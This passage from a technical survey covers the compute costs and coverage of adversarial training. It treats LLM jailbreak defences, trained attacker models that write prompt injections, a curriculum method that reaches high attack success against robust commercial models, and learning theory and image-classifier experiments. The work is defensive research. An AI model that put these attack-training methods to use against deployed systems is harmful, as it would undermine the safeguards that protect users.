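| Model and training | GCG | Genetic attack | Rewriting attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
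| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, embeddings | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Embedding training consistently reduced the success of GCG and the genetic attack, but its effect on the rewriting attack ranged from none to complete protection. The R2D2 model also refused more than half of the harmless requests, which were phrased as commands like the harmful ones in its training data. (The paper's text gives 40%, not 60%, for the rewriting attack against R2D2.)

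*MixAT* later tested CAT and R2D2 models with a wider range of attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 70% of requests to a Zephyr-7B model trained with CAT and on 77.5% of requests to the R2D2 model. Training with the paper's own combination of rewritten prompts and embedding changes reduced this to 15% and cost $10.60 in computing. Making GCG attacks 10% of the training examples reduced it further to 7.5%, but raised the cost on the same hardware to $80.20.

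### Hidden layers and pruned copies

Latent adversarial training changes the activations in a model's hidden layers instead of its input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed it as a defence against failures for which the developer has no examples. They reasoned that hidden layers hold the more abstract concepts that a model uses to make predictions, so a change there could represent many different inputs.

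Sheshadri and colleagues steered these changes towards specific harmful answers, perturbed four layers at once, and combined the method with embedding training. On Llama3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and a rewriting attack's fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. The combined training took nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training.

He, Lin and colleagues calculated how the computation divides between attacking and training. In their R2D2 runs, updating the model took less than 3% of the total, which includes the attack search and the training on its results but not the initial training of the classifiers or the final robustness tests. In latent adversarial training, an eight-step search for the worst perturbation took about two-thirds of the computation. If attacks required no computation, latent training would therefore need about a third as much computation as it does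 now, and R2D2 less than a thirtieth as much.

Their own method reduces the computation needed for both parts of latent training. It trains a small added module instead of the whole model, and it searches for perturbations on a pruned copy that lacks a quarter of the neurons in certain layers. Together, these changes reduced computation per step by an average of 29.6% on film-review classification. The success rate of GCG rose from 2% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 10% to 26% on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 14% to 33% on Pythia-1.4B.

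Heavier pruning soon made the training attacks useless. On Pythia-1.4B, removing a quarter of these neurons from the copy reduced computation by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised the rate to 89%. The choice of neurons mattered as much as their number, since removing a random quarter raised it to 95%.

R2D2 was still the best defence on a task that compares short passwords, where the attack added about as much text as the input contained. GCG succeeded in 4% of cases against R2D2, 52% against He, Lin and colleagues' method and 88% against ordinary latent training. Training on internal perturbations, which takes little compute, can therefore miss attacks that a search over real text would find.

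### Savings that need only queries

| Way of saving | Access needed | Possible with queries alone |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbing embeddings | The target's weights and gradients | No |
| Perturbing hidden layers | The target's weights, gradients and activations | No |
| Attacking a pruned copy | The target's weights and gradients, to make the copy | No |
| Storing and updating attacks | Queries to the target | Yes, with a search that uses queries |
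| Attacking a separate surrogate | A similar model's weights and queries to the target | Yes |
| Training an attacker model | Queries to the target and a score for each response | Yes |

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can store attacks and, after each training job, test each one with a single query to see which still work. A new search can start from those that fail. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) notes that a surrogate model can also save queries.

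Rewritten prompts are another inexpensive source. *MixAT* generated them with another language model for less than $1 per training run, using 40 persuasion strategies. Zephyr-7B trained on these prompts alone resisted three rewriting attacks well, with each attack succeeding on 2.5% to 15% of requests. But the training left much of the attack space uncovered. GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests, and 77.5% of requests were vulnerable to at least one attack.

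### Training a model to attack

Most attacks start a new search for every input. *AdvPrompter* (2024) instead trains a language model to generate attacks, so that the search done during training also serves later requests of the same kind. This is called amortisation, because it spreads a large initial cost over many uses. The attacker model pays for itself after *N*\* attacks, where

$$N^*=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{search}}-C_{\text{use}}}$$

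*C*<sub>train</sub> is the cost of training the attacker, *C*<sub>search</sub> is the cost of generating one attack by ordinary search, and *C*<sub>use</sub> is the cost of generating one with the trained attacker's help.

*Beyond Random Starts* (2026) reports the computation used to attack models that process both images and text. A trained generator provides a better starting point for each image, which shortens the search from 300 steps to 100 and saves about 595 trillion operations per image. Training the generator took 13.1 million trillion operations, which the savings offset after about 22,000 images.

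The target model changes during adversarial training, so the attack generator may have to change too. With these figures, a generator that stayed useful for 100 passes over 50,000 images would reduce computation by about 66%. If the developer had to train a new generator for every pass, the reduction would be only 37%.

Updating the attacker and the defender in turn avoids starting again each time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does this with two language models. The attacker generates several separate conversations for each harmful goal, and a scoring model rates every response. The attacker learns to raise this score, while the defender learns to lower it and to answer harmless requests. The attacker doesn't need access to the defender's weights, but someone must be able to retrain the defender repeatedly.

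An attacker trained with queries can be useful well beyond its training data. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write prompt injections, using 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. They then used it on 13 benchmarks, where it generated ten candidates per case and achieved higher success rates than methods that search separately for each case. It learned only from whether each attempt worked. (Trained attackers can also settle on a few repeated attacks, which limits the variety of the resulting training set.)

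*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses an existing language model that can fill in text in any order, so the developer doesn't have to train an attacker. Given a harmful response, this model generates prompts that could have led to it, and the developer tests a few of them on the target.

### The cold-start problem

An attacker model that learns by comparing groups of attempts gains nothing from a group in which all of them fail. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call the lack of any early success the cold-start problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group of *K* attempts contains both successes and failures is

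$$\Lambda=1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

With eight attempts per group and a success rate of 1%, about 7.7% of groups provide a signal, so the attacker makes about 100 queries for each useful group. With a success rate of 0.01%, it makes about 10,000. Larger groups hardly help when successes are this rare, because the number of queries grows as fast as the chance that a group contains a success.

Yin, Jin and colleagues encountered the cold-start problem with two of OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. Attackers trained directly against either model succeeded on 0% of tasks, even with ten attempts per task. The researchers then trained an attacker against GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra in turn, from least to most robust. With ten attempts per task, this attacker succeeded on 93.8% of tasks against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

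The intermediate models have to be close enough in robustness. When the series began with the weaker GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the attacker reached only 1.4% against Luna. When it went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra, it reached 1.6%. *Climbing the Hill* recommends testing the current attacker on the next model before each stage, which costs far less than a failed training run. Training can continue if the success rate is above zero.

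The developer has to run this series only once if the attacker also works on other models. Without further training, the attacker from the Terra stage succeeded on 47.3% of tasks against GPT-6-Luna and 35.5% against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, compared with 0% and 0.2% for the original attacker. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised its success rate on that model to 82.3%, and the resulting attacker reached 73.9% against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3.

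Adversarial training can recreate the cold start, because the attacker succeeds less often against a more robust defender and so has fewer successes to learn from. A developer who keeps earlier versions of the defended model could use them as intermediate targets, although Yin, Jin and colleagues tested intermediate targets only with a series of separate models.

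## What theory says about attack calls and coverage

Each attack takes queries to generate, so a developer can train on only a finite number of them. How much of the attack space these attacks cover depends on the definition of coverage. The strictest definition counts an altered input as covered only if it is close to a training attack.

Suppose an input has *d* values between 0 and 1, and every possible input must lie within 0.25 of some training attack in each value. One attack then covers a cube with sides of 0.5, which is a fraction (1/2)<sup>*d*</sup> of the whole space, so full coverage takes at least 2<sup>*d*</sup> attacks. A grid whose points use only the values 0.25 and 0.75 achieves this minimum. The grid has 1,024 points for *d* = 10, and about 10<sup>925</sup> for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. Limiting the attacker to changes of up to 0.03 doesn't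 reduce the number of attacks needed if they must cover those changes to within 0.015, because each value still needs two settings.

Developers evidently do not need such a grid. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues takes 784 pixel values, and it resisted most attacks after training on a tiny fraction of 2<sup>784</sup> altered images. Correcting a predictor's answer on one altered image usually corrects it on many similar ones, because the learner generalises. The complexity of the predictor class (all the predictors the learner could return) may therefore matter more than the size of the attack space.

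### When a few queries settle robustness

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, studied when queries alone can show whether a predictor is robust. In their simplest example, the predictor labels points on a plane according to which side of a straight line they fall on, and an attacker may move a point anywhere within a diamond centred on it. Querying the centre and the four corners is enough to tell whether any move within the diamond changes the label, because a line that separates any part of the diamond from the centre also separates at least one corner. In *d* dimensions the diamond has 2*d* corners, so the same argument gives 6,144 corner queries for a linear classifier of 32-by-32 colour images.

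This result depends on the shape of the attack space. If the attacker may move the point anywhere within a disc of radius 1, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc between two queried points. A finite number is enough if the check must still detect every vulnerability within radius 1 but may also reject predictors that fail only between radius 1 and radius 1 + γ. The developer can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. The polygon needs 23 corners for γ = 0.01 and 223 for γ = 0.0001.

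Even a simple class of predictors can be impossible to check. Ashtiani and colleagues consider predictors that label one point on the plane positive and every other point negative. This class has a VC dimension of 1, meaning that the largest set of points it can label in every possible way has one point. A low VC dimension means that ordinary learning needs few examples. But no finite number of queries can certify these predictors, even with slack, because the positive point can always be somewhere not yet queried.

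Their main theorem assumes an attacker that finds an adversarial example for every input that has one, queries the predictor only on permitted alterations, and needs a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. The theorem also assumes that some predictor in the class is perfectly robust, and that a few labelled points are always enough to summarise a sample and rebuild a predictor from the class. Under these conditions, robust learning needs little more data than ordinary learning needs when no predictor is perfect.

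The proof uses the attacker's queries in place of the whole attack space. If the attacker uses at most *C* queries per input, *m* inputs produce at most *Cm* queried points. A predictor that labels all these points correctly must be robust on the original inputs, since otherwise the attacker would have found an error. Robust learning therefore reduces to ordinary learning on a training set that is larger by a constant factor.

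Ashtiani and colleagues also conclude that if robust learning needs much more data than ordinary learning, then adversarial examples must take many queries to find. The difficulty of robust learning may therefore not matter when attackers have limited query budgets. The need for many queries also hinders a defender with query-only access, whose own search takes as many as the attacker's. Real searches can also miss adversarial examples that exist, whereas the theorem assumes they do not.

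### Training when the attack space is known

Robust training can also make use of a learning algorithm that has no robustness of its own. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, assume that the developer knows every permitted alteration of each training input, and that some predictor in the class labels them all correctly. Each input has at most *N* alterations. The developer also has an ordinary learner, which usually returns a predictor with a low error rate when given enough examples. The method uses boosting, which combines many imperfect predictors:

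1. List every alteration of every training input with its correct label, and give them all equal weight.
2. Draw a random sample according to the weights and train the ordinary learner on it. Repeat this step if the resulting predictor is wrong on more than a third of the total weight.
3. Reduce the weight of the alterations that this predictor labels correctly, so that the next sample contains more of the others.
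4. After enough rounds, classify by a majority vote of all the predictors.

With each round, the maximum share of alterations that the vote can get wrong shrinks by a constant factor. There are at most *mN* alterations of *m* training inputs, so once this share is below 1/(*mN*), no errors remain. The number of rounds therefore grows only with the logarithm of *mN*. A second layer of boosting ensures that the final predictor can be rebuilt from a small number of the original inputs, which limits its error on new inputs. Together, the two layers need about (log *m* + log *N*)² calls to the learner, and the number of training inputs needed does not depend on *N*.

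Montasser and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can avoid the logarithm. They constructed a learner that gives as little help as possible while still meeting a target error rate α. Each call leaves at least a fraction α/2 of the previously mislabelled alterations uncorrected. Some errors therefore remain until the number of calls *T* reaches

$$T\ge\frac{\log N}{\log(2/\alpha)}$$

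If an image has 3,072 values with two settings each, *N* is 2<sup>3072</sup>, or about 10<sup>925</sup>. With a target error rate of 1%, the lower bound is 402 calls, far fewer than *N*.

However, each of these calls is a training run, not a query to a finished model. The method also has to list every alteration at the start and keep a weight for each, so the logarithm limits the number of training runs but does not reduce the work of processing the attack space.

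### Learning from an attack oracle

A developer who can only query does not have such a list. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, replace the list with an attack oracle. Given a predictor and a labelled input, the oracle either returns a permitted alteration that the predictor gets wrong or guarantees that none exists.

The method also needs an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates its predictor after each mistake. The Littlestone dimension *D* of a class is the largest number of mistakes that the best online learner can be forced to make when some predictor in the class fits all the examples.

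A class might contain 1,024 malware detectors, each of which flags a file when a score exceeds a different cutoff. If an online learner always uses the middle cutoff among those still possible, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. This class has *D* = 10 but a VC dimension of only 1.

The simplest algorithm in the paper calls the oracle on each training input in turn. When the oracle returns an attack, the algorithm gives it to the online learner with the correct label and continues with the updated predictor. It stops after a complete pass in which the oracle finds no attack.

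Every attack is a mistake by the online learner, so there can be at most *D* attacks. Every pass except the last includes at least one attack, which limits the algorithm to *D* + 1 passes and (*D* + 1)*m* calls. The final predictor depends on at most *D* attacks, so a few training inputs and the oracle are enough to rebuild it. A predictor with such a short description is unlikely to fit a large sample by chance. Reaching a robust risk of α therefore takes roughly *D*/α training inputs, plus a term for the required confidence.

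With the 1,024 cutoffs and 1,000 training inputs, the algorithm makes at most 11,000 calls, and at most 10 of them return an attack. The other calls only confirm that the current predictor is robust on an input, so it can take thousands of calls to show that training needs no more attacks. A customer of a hosted model would also need a new training job after each attack.

The paper's second algorithm needs fewer training inputs but many more calls. It runs the first algorithm on every small subset of the training data. It then uses the resulting predictors to get a representative set of alterations from the oracle, and applies boosting to them. In the table, *V* is the VC dimension and *W* is the dual VC dimension, which reverses the roles of predictors and inputs. The expressions omit constants, logarithms and the required confidence.

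| Algorithm | Training inputs | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes | *D*/α | *D*²/α |
| Subsets and boosting | *VW*²/α | 2<sup>*V*²*W*²</sup>*D* + *VW*²/α |

If *V* and *W* are both 3, the power of two in the last row is 2<sup>81</sup>, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Saving data this way makes no sense for a defender limited mainly by the number of queries. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the exponential growth.

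They also proved that some calls are unavoidable. If a class contains *k* cutoff-type predictors, some learning problem requires at least log₂(*k* − 1)/2 oracle calls, or about five for the 1,024 cutoffs. In the proof, the learner already knows everything about the ordinary inputs, so more ordinary data cannot replace these calls. It does not know which of *k* attack spaces applies, and each call provides limited information about that, so the number of calls needed grows with the logarithm of *k*.

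For cutoffs, the lower bound on the number of calls is proportional to *D*. For other classes, the proven lower bound grows only as log log *D*, far below the upper bound. If *D* is infinite, no finite number of calls is enough for every attack space, even for a single cutoff that can be any real number.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so *D* is finite, but it may still be large. An online learner that predicts by majority vote can rule out at least half of the remaining predictors after each successful attack, so *D* is at most the number of bits needed to specify one predictor. For a neural network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the bound is 112 billion successful attacks. *D* could be much lower, but this bound is too large to help plan a training run.

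All these bounds assume that some predictor in the class resists every permitted attack. When none does, the simpler of the paper's two methods guarantees a robust risk of at most twice the best achievable, plus α. If the best predictor in the class fails on 30% of inputs, the learned predictor may fail on up to 60% plus α.

### When the attack can fail

Real attack programs search for a limited time. When a search finds nothing, the predictor may be robust or the search may have been too weak. The algorithm that stops after a pass in which the search finds no attacks will stop sooner with a weaker search, even though the resulting predictor is less robust. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained against a one-step attack.

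Failed searches also use the most queries. In the cutoff example, at least 10,990 of 11,000 calls return no attack. If each of these used the full 10,000 queries that Krone and colleagues allowed, they would take about 110 million queries in total, and we still wouldn't know whether a stronger attack would succeed. Counting each call as a single step leaves these queries out. For the predictors with one positive point, a perfect oracle would have to find that point, which no finite number of queries can guarantee.

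Montasser and colleagues prove a weaker result for fallible attacks. The developer attacks one new input after another, updates the predictor after each successful attack, and keeps the first predictor that withstands enough attacks in a row. That predictor will probably have a low failure rate against the same attack in future. The guarantee holds only if the attack program does not change and some predictor in the class always withstands it.

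The length of the run follows from a short calculation. A predictor that fails more than 1% of the time has a chance of less than 0.99<sup>*k*</sup> of surviving *k* attacks. With *D* = 10, the developer tests at most 11 predictors. To keep the total chance of accepting a bad one below 1%, *k* must satisfy

$$11\times0.99^{k}\le0.01$$

This takes 697 attacks in a row, or at most 7,667 attacks across all the predictors. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that another attack program may succeed much more often against the surviving predictor, and the same program may too if its owner changes it in response to the defence. They suggest the method is still useful as a general way to turn any newly discovered attack into a defence.

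A developer who keeps updating the model after release can also have a guarantee against changing attackers. Each successful attack is again a mistake by the online learner, so attackers can succeed at most *D* times in total, whatever methods they use. However, the developer must notice every successful attack, learn the correct label and update the model, which is more realistic for a hosted service than for software installed on customers' computers. This is harder for language models, because the judge that labels the responses makes mistakes. The bound also doesn't limit when the last success can happen, so a long period without successful attacks does not show that the model is safe.

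### Matching an attacker with full access

The theorems on attack oracles do not count the queries that a search uses. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries a query-limited attacker needs to achieve half the success of an attacker with white-box access.

The attacker can make only a limited number of queries, but it has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm. It does not know the training examples, which determine exactly where the classifier makes errors. After the queries, the attacker must choose a rule for altering every future input, with no further access to the classifier. Attacks built on a surrogate model work in much the same way.

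The lower bound comes from counting possible answers. With two classes, *q* queries can produce at most 2<sup>*q*</sup> different sequences of answers, so the attacker has at most 2<sup>*q*</sup> rules to choose from. Suppose any single rule works well enough on at most a share *s* of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the rules together then work on a share of at most 2<sup>*q*</sup>*s*. If the attack may fail on a share κ of classifiers, this gives

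$$q\ge\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

If the best rule works on one classifier in a million and the attack is allowed to fail on 1% of classifiers, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. More variation in the possible decision boundaries reduces the fraction of classifiers on which the best rule works, *s*, and makes the attack harder.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, shows this effect. Głuch and Urbanke place the data on two parallel lines, one for each class. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby examples, so an attacker who queries one stretch learns almost nothing about the others. To get within some constant factor of white-box success, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. The theorem does not specify this factor, which may be stricter than one half.

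If the classifier's boundary is instead a straight line fitted to the same data, two binary searches find two points on it, which determine the whole line. Głuch and Urbanke therefore expect the number of queries an attack needs not to depend on the size of the training set. A defender who corrects a nearest-neighbour classifier in one place leaves distant weaknesses unchanged, whereas moving a straight line affects the whole boundary. A model that is hard to attack with queries may therefore gain less from training on each attack.

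They also consider a small network that has to separate two concentric spheres in *d* dimensions. For a simplified model of its errors, they prove that an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to *d* to achieve some share of white-box success, which they again leave unspecified. They conjecture that about *d*² queries would be enough for the real network, because its decision boundary can be described by about *d*² numbers. The experiments they cite use 500 dimensions, which would put the number of queries between about 500 and 250,000, ignoring constant factors.

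The bound assumes that the attacker does not know the training examples. This is true of a customer testing a hosted model, but not of the developers who trained it. With unlimited computing power and a deterministic learning algorithm, the developers could reconstruct the classifier without any queries. The theorem therefore sets no minimum number of queries for them, although their searches are still demanding in practice because their computing power is limited.

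Głuch and Urbanke also describe a way to add randomness to any accurate classifier so that attackers need more queries. Ignoring constants, the number needed is at least the distance between the classes divided by the product of √*d* and the permitted change. For a 32-by-32 colour image, √*d* is about 55, so a guarantee of 10 queries would cover only changes smaller than about 1/550 of the distance between the classes.

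### Estimating which attacks a search has missed

None of these theorems measures how much of the attack space a particular training set covers. A developer can estimate coverage by counting attack strategies, as He and colleagues do for prompt injection. If training on one example of a strategy protects the model against all its variants, which is an optimistic assumption, coverage depends only on which strategies the search has found.

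Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that a successful attack found by the search uses strategy *i*. If the finds are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss this strategy is (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>. The missed mass *M*<sub>n</sub> is the combined probability of all the strategies still unfound, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

The table applies this to three strategies after 50 finds.

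| Strategy | Probability per find | Chance that it is still unfound | Contribution to expected missed mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10<sup>−50</sup> | almost 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| C | 0.01 | 60.5% | 0.61% |

The expected missed mass is about 0.7%, so the next attack the search finds has about a 0.7% chance of using a new strategy. Even so, the search has probably not found strategy C.

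In practice, developers don't know the probabilities or even the number of strategies. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, requires neither. It divides the number of strategies found exactly once by the total number of finds:

$$\widehat{M}_n=\frac{\text{strategies found exactly once}}{n}$$

If 50 finds include four strategies that each appear only once, the estimated missed mass is 4/50, or 8%. The method works because the probability of finding strategy *i* exactly once in *n* finds is *np*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Summing this over all strategies and dividing by *n* gives the expected missed mass after *n* − 1 finds, which is almost the same as the missed mass after *n* finds that the developer wants.

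For strategies A, B and C, the estimate averages 0.70% over many repetitions, compared with a true expected value of 0.69%. A single set of 50 finds is much less informative, because the estimate can only be 0%, 2%, 4% and so on. About 58% of the time, the search misses strategy C and the estimate is zero.

A developer can get a more cautious figure for the missed mass by listing the known strategies and then collecting a second set of finds. If none of 50 finds in the second set uses an unlisted strategy, the developer can be 95% confident that the missed mass is below 5.8%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 finds with no unlisted strategy.

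All these calculations are valid only if the attacks are found independently. Attacks evolved from one another, or generated by an attacker model that has converged on a few patterns, provide less information than the same number of independent attacks.

### Attackers who choose the missed strategy

Suppose the trained model blocks every strategy in its training set and no others. If attackers draw strategies with the same probabilities as the developer's search, the missed mass predicts their success rate, which averages about 0.7% after 50 finds. An attacker who knows strategy C can use it every time, and has a 60.5% chance of facing a model with no protection against it, in which case every attempt succeeds.

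Robust risk assumes this kind of attacker, because it is calculated from the worst permitted alteration of each input. A low average loss over likely attacks therefore cannot guarantee low robust risk, even if the developer estimates that average accurately. Testing the model on more attacks from the same search would also give a reassuring result, since only about one in a hundred of them would use strategy C.

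Finding strategy C with 95% probability takes 299 successful attacks, or about 3,000 attempts if one in ten succeeds. Training the model against A and B first would make every later success an example of C, but C would still succeed only about once per 1,000 attempts, so the search would again need about 3,000. Regenerating attacks against the retrained model reduces this number only if the search also shifts its attempts from A and B to other strategies.

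With a perfect attack oracle, training would need only four calls for a given input. Each of the first three would return an example of a different strategy, which the model would learn to block before the next call. The fourth would confirm that no strategies remained. An imperfect search needs more calls for the same three strategies because it finds rare ones only by chance.

The probabilities are also specific to the developer's search tool, and a strategy that this tool rarely produces may be the first that another attacker tries. A strategy that the tool cannot produce, such as a file edit that AIMED cannot make, has zero probability. It therefore adds nothing to the missed mass, and further searching with that tool will never reveal it.

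## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers can specify exactly which changes an attacker may make to an image, train a model on some of those changes, and test it on others. Their experiments show how far robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training, and how much a defender without access to gradients can achieve with queries.

### Protecting a classifier that the defender cannot change

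A defender who cannot alter a classifier can still alter the images that reach it. Zhang and colleagues placed a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier and aimed for a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the predicted label. The proof relies on randomised smoothing:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Pass every copy through the denoiser and then through the classifier.
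3. Output the label that the most copies receive.

If a share *p* of the noisy copies receives the winning label, no change shorter than *r* can overturn the vote, where

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues used σ = 0.5, so 84% agreement certifies a radius of 0.5 and 93% agreement certifies 0.75. The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels.

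An ordinary classifier often mislabels noisy images, so few copies agree and the certified radius is small. The denoiser has to fix this. Its training loss has two parts, the squared difference between the denoised image and the original, and the difference between the classifier's scores for the two. The first part needs no access to the classifier. For the second, the developer has to know how the classifier's scores respond to a small change in its input:

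$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\approx\Big(\frac{\partial D_\theta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\hat g$$

*D*<sub>θ</sub> is the denoiser and θ its parameters. The developer can compute the first factor exactly. The second, *ĝ*, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, which the developer estimates from queries the same way an attacker would.

With 192 random directions and 3,072 values, the square-root rule gives a cosine of about 0.25 between the estimated and true gradients, and the resulting denoiser was poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an autoencoder, whose encoder network compresses each image to 192 numbers and whose decoder network rebuilds the image from them. They trained it to reproduce images, which takes no queries. They then placed the encoder after the denoiser and treated the decoder and classifier together as the new black box. This left 192 slopes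 to estimate, few enough to measure one at a time.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| How the denoiser was trained | Directions queried per estimate | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
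| Exact gradients, no autoencoder | none | 71.8% | 51.7% | 30.2% | 11.9% |
| Exact gradients, autoencoder | none | 76.0% | 59.1% | 38.5% | 18.2% |
| Queries, no autoencoder, random directions | 20 | 19.5% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Queries, no autoencoder, random directions | 192 | 44.8% | 19.2% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Queries, autoencoder, random directions | 20 | 42.7% | 29.6% | 17.9% | 8.5% |
| Queries, autoencoder, random directions | 192 | 63.1% | 45.7% | 27.8% | 10.9% |
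| Queries, autoencoder, one number at a time | 192 | 72.2% | 54.9% | 35.5% | 16.4% |

Reducing the number of slopes to estimate helped more than adding queries. With the autoencoder, 20 directions gave better certified accuracy than 192 directions without it. Measuring the slope along each of the autoencoder's 192 numbers separately also beat using 192 random directions, because random directions overlap and leave some of the space unmeasured. The best query-trained system outperformed a denoiser trained with exact gradients but no autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's additional smoothing of the images.

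The method still takes many queries. The best result came from 600 epochs of training on 50,000 images, with 193 queries per image in each epoch (one for every number and one for the starting point). That is about 5.8 billion queries, slightly more than the 5 billion calculated earlier for 100 epochs of adversarial training with 1,000-query attacks. An epoch took 29 minutes on one GPU, compared with one minute when exact gradients were available, so the full run would take about 12 days. Training the denoiser first without the classifier and then using queries for only 200 epochs took a third as many queries, but certified accuracy at 0.5 fell from 35.5% to 26.3%.

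The method uses all these queries to train the defence rather than to search for attacks, so it is a form of smoothing and not adversarial training proper. Its certificate holds for every change within the radius, however an attacker finds it, so protection there does not depend on a sample of attacks. The certificate guarantees nothing beyond the radius, where most rotations and weather effects lie. The method also requires extra computation after training, since each prediction is a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

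The autoencoder discarded much of the detail in larger images. For pictures from ten ImageNet classes, it compressed each image from 150,528 values to 1,152. Accuracy without attack was 63.6%, compared with 89.3% for a denoiser trained with exact gradients and no autoencoder.

*DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed the autoencoder. Its training method changes a network's parameters one at a time and measures how each change affects the loss. To save queries, it measures only a small share of the parameters at each step and varies which ones. A pruning test that also needs only queries sets that share for each layer. With the same 1,152 queries per gradient estimate, accuracy without attack rose to 86.0%, and certified accuracy at 0.5 rose from 43.1% to 61.8%, compared with 68.9% with exact gradients. Chen and colleagues caution that larger models remain difficult. The largest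 standard network they report training from scratch with this method had about 270,000 parameters.

### Attacks borrowed from other models

A defender who can retrain the classifier can avoid querying it during the search by crafting attacks on other models. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* to solve a problem with one-step attacks. A classifier trained against attacks computed from its own gradient can reduce its loss either by becoming robust or by making its gradient misleading, so that the attacks no longer work well.

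They found signs of the second outcome in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. After adversarial training, one-step attacks using the classifier's own gradient caused errors on 26.6% of images. The same kind of attack crafted on an undefended model caused errors on 36.3%, even though making it required no access to the trained classifier. When the researchers made a small random change to each image before computing the trained classifier's gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

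Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its attacks from fixed, pretrained models. For each batch, the developer randomly picks either the current classifier or one of the fixed models as the source of attacks. Updates to the classifier cannot weaken the attacks from fixed models, and the developer can generate those attacks in advance. The table gives the highest error rate across 20 transferred attacks, all crafted on models not used in training.

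| Classifier | Sources of training attacks | Error without attack | Highest error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two fixed models | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three fixed models | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8% | 34.5% |
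| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two fixed models | 20.2% | 27.0% |

Adding a third fixed model reduced the error by only 0.6 percentage points. It also left fewer training batches for attacks on the classifier's own gradient, and the error rate under those attacks rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly because the classifier cannot influence the attacks, and that the greater variety of attacks adds little.

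Their theoretical guarantee limits the error from a future transferred attack only if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. The Inception ResNet v2 model came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. But by April 2020, a newer transfer attack had reduced its accuracy to 22%, as the researchers reported in an addition to the paper. By then, adversarial training with multi-step attacks had also been extended to ImageNet, and they considered it the better defence.

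### One set of attacks generated before training

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, generated every attack in advance. Their method, Data-centric Robust Learning, adds 100,000 attacked images to the 50,000 originals in CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training over 100 epochs generates 5 million attacks, 50 times as many. Yang, Lin and colleagues generated their attacks with ordinary surrogate models that have the same architecture as the target. In each epoch, they trained the classifier on the images for which it was least confident of the correct label.

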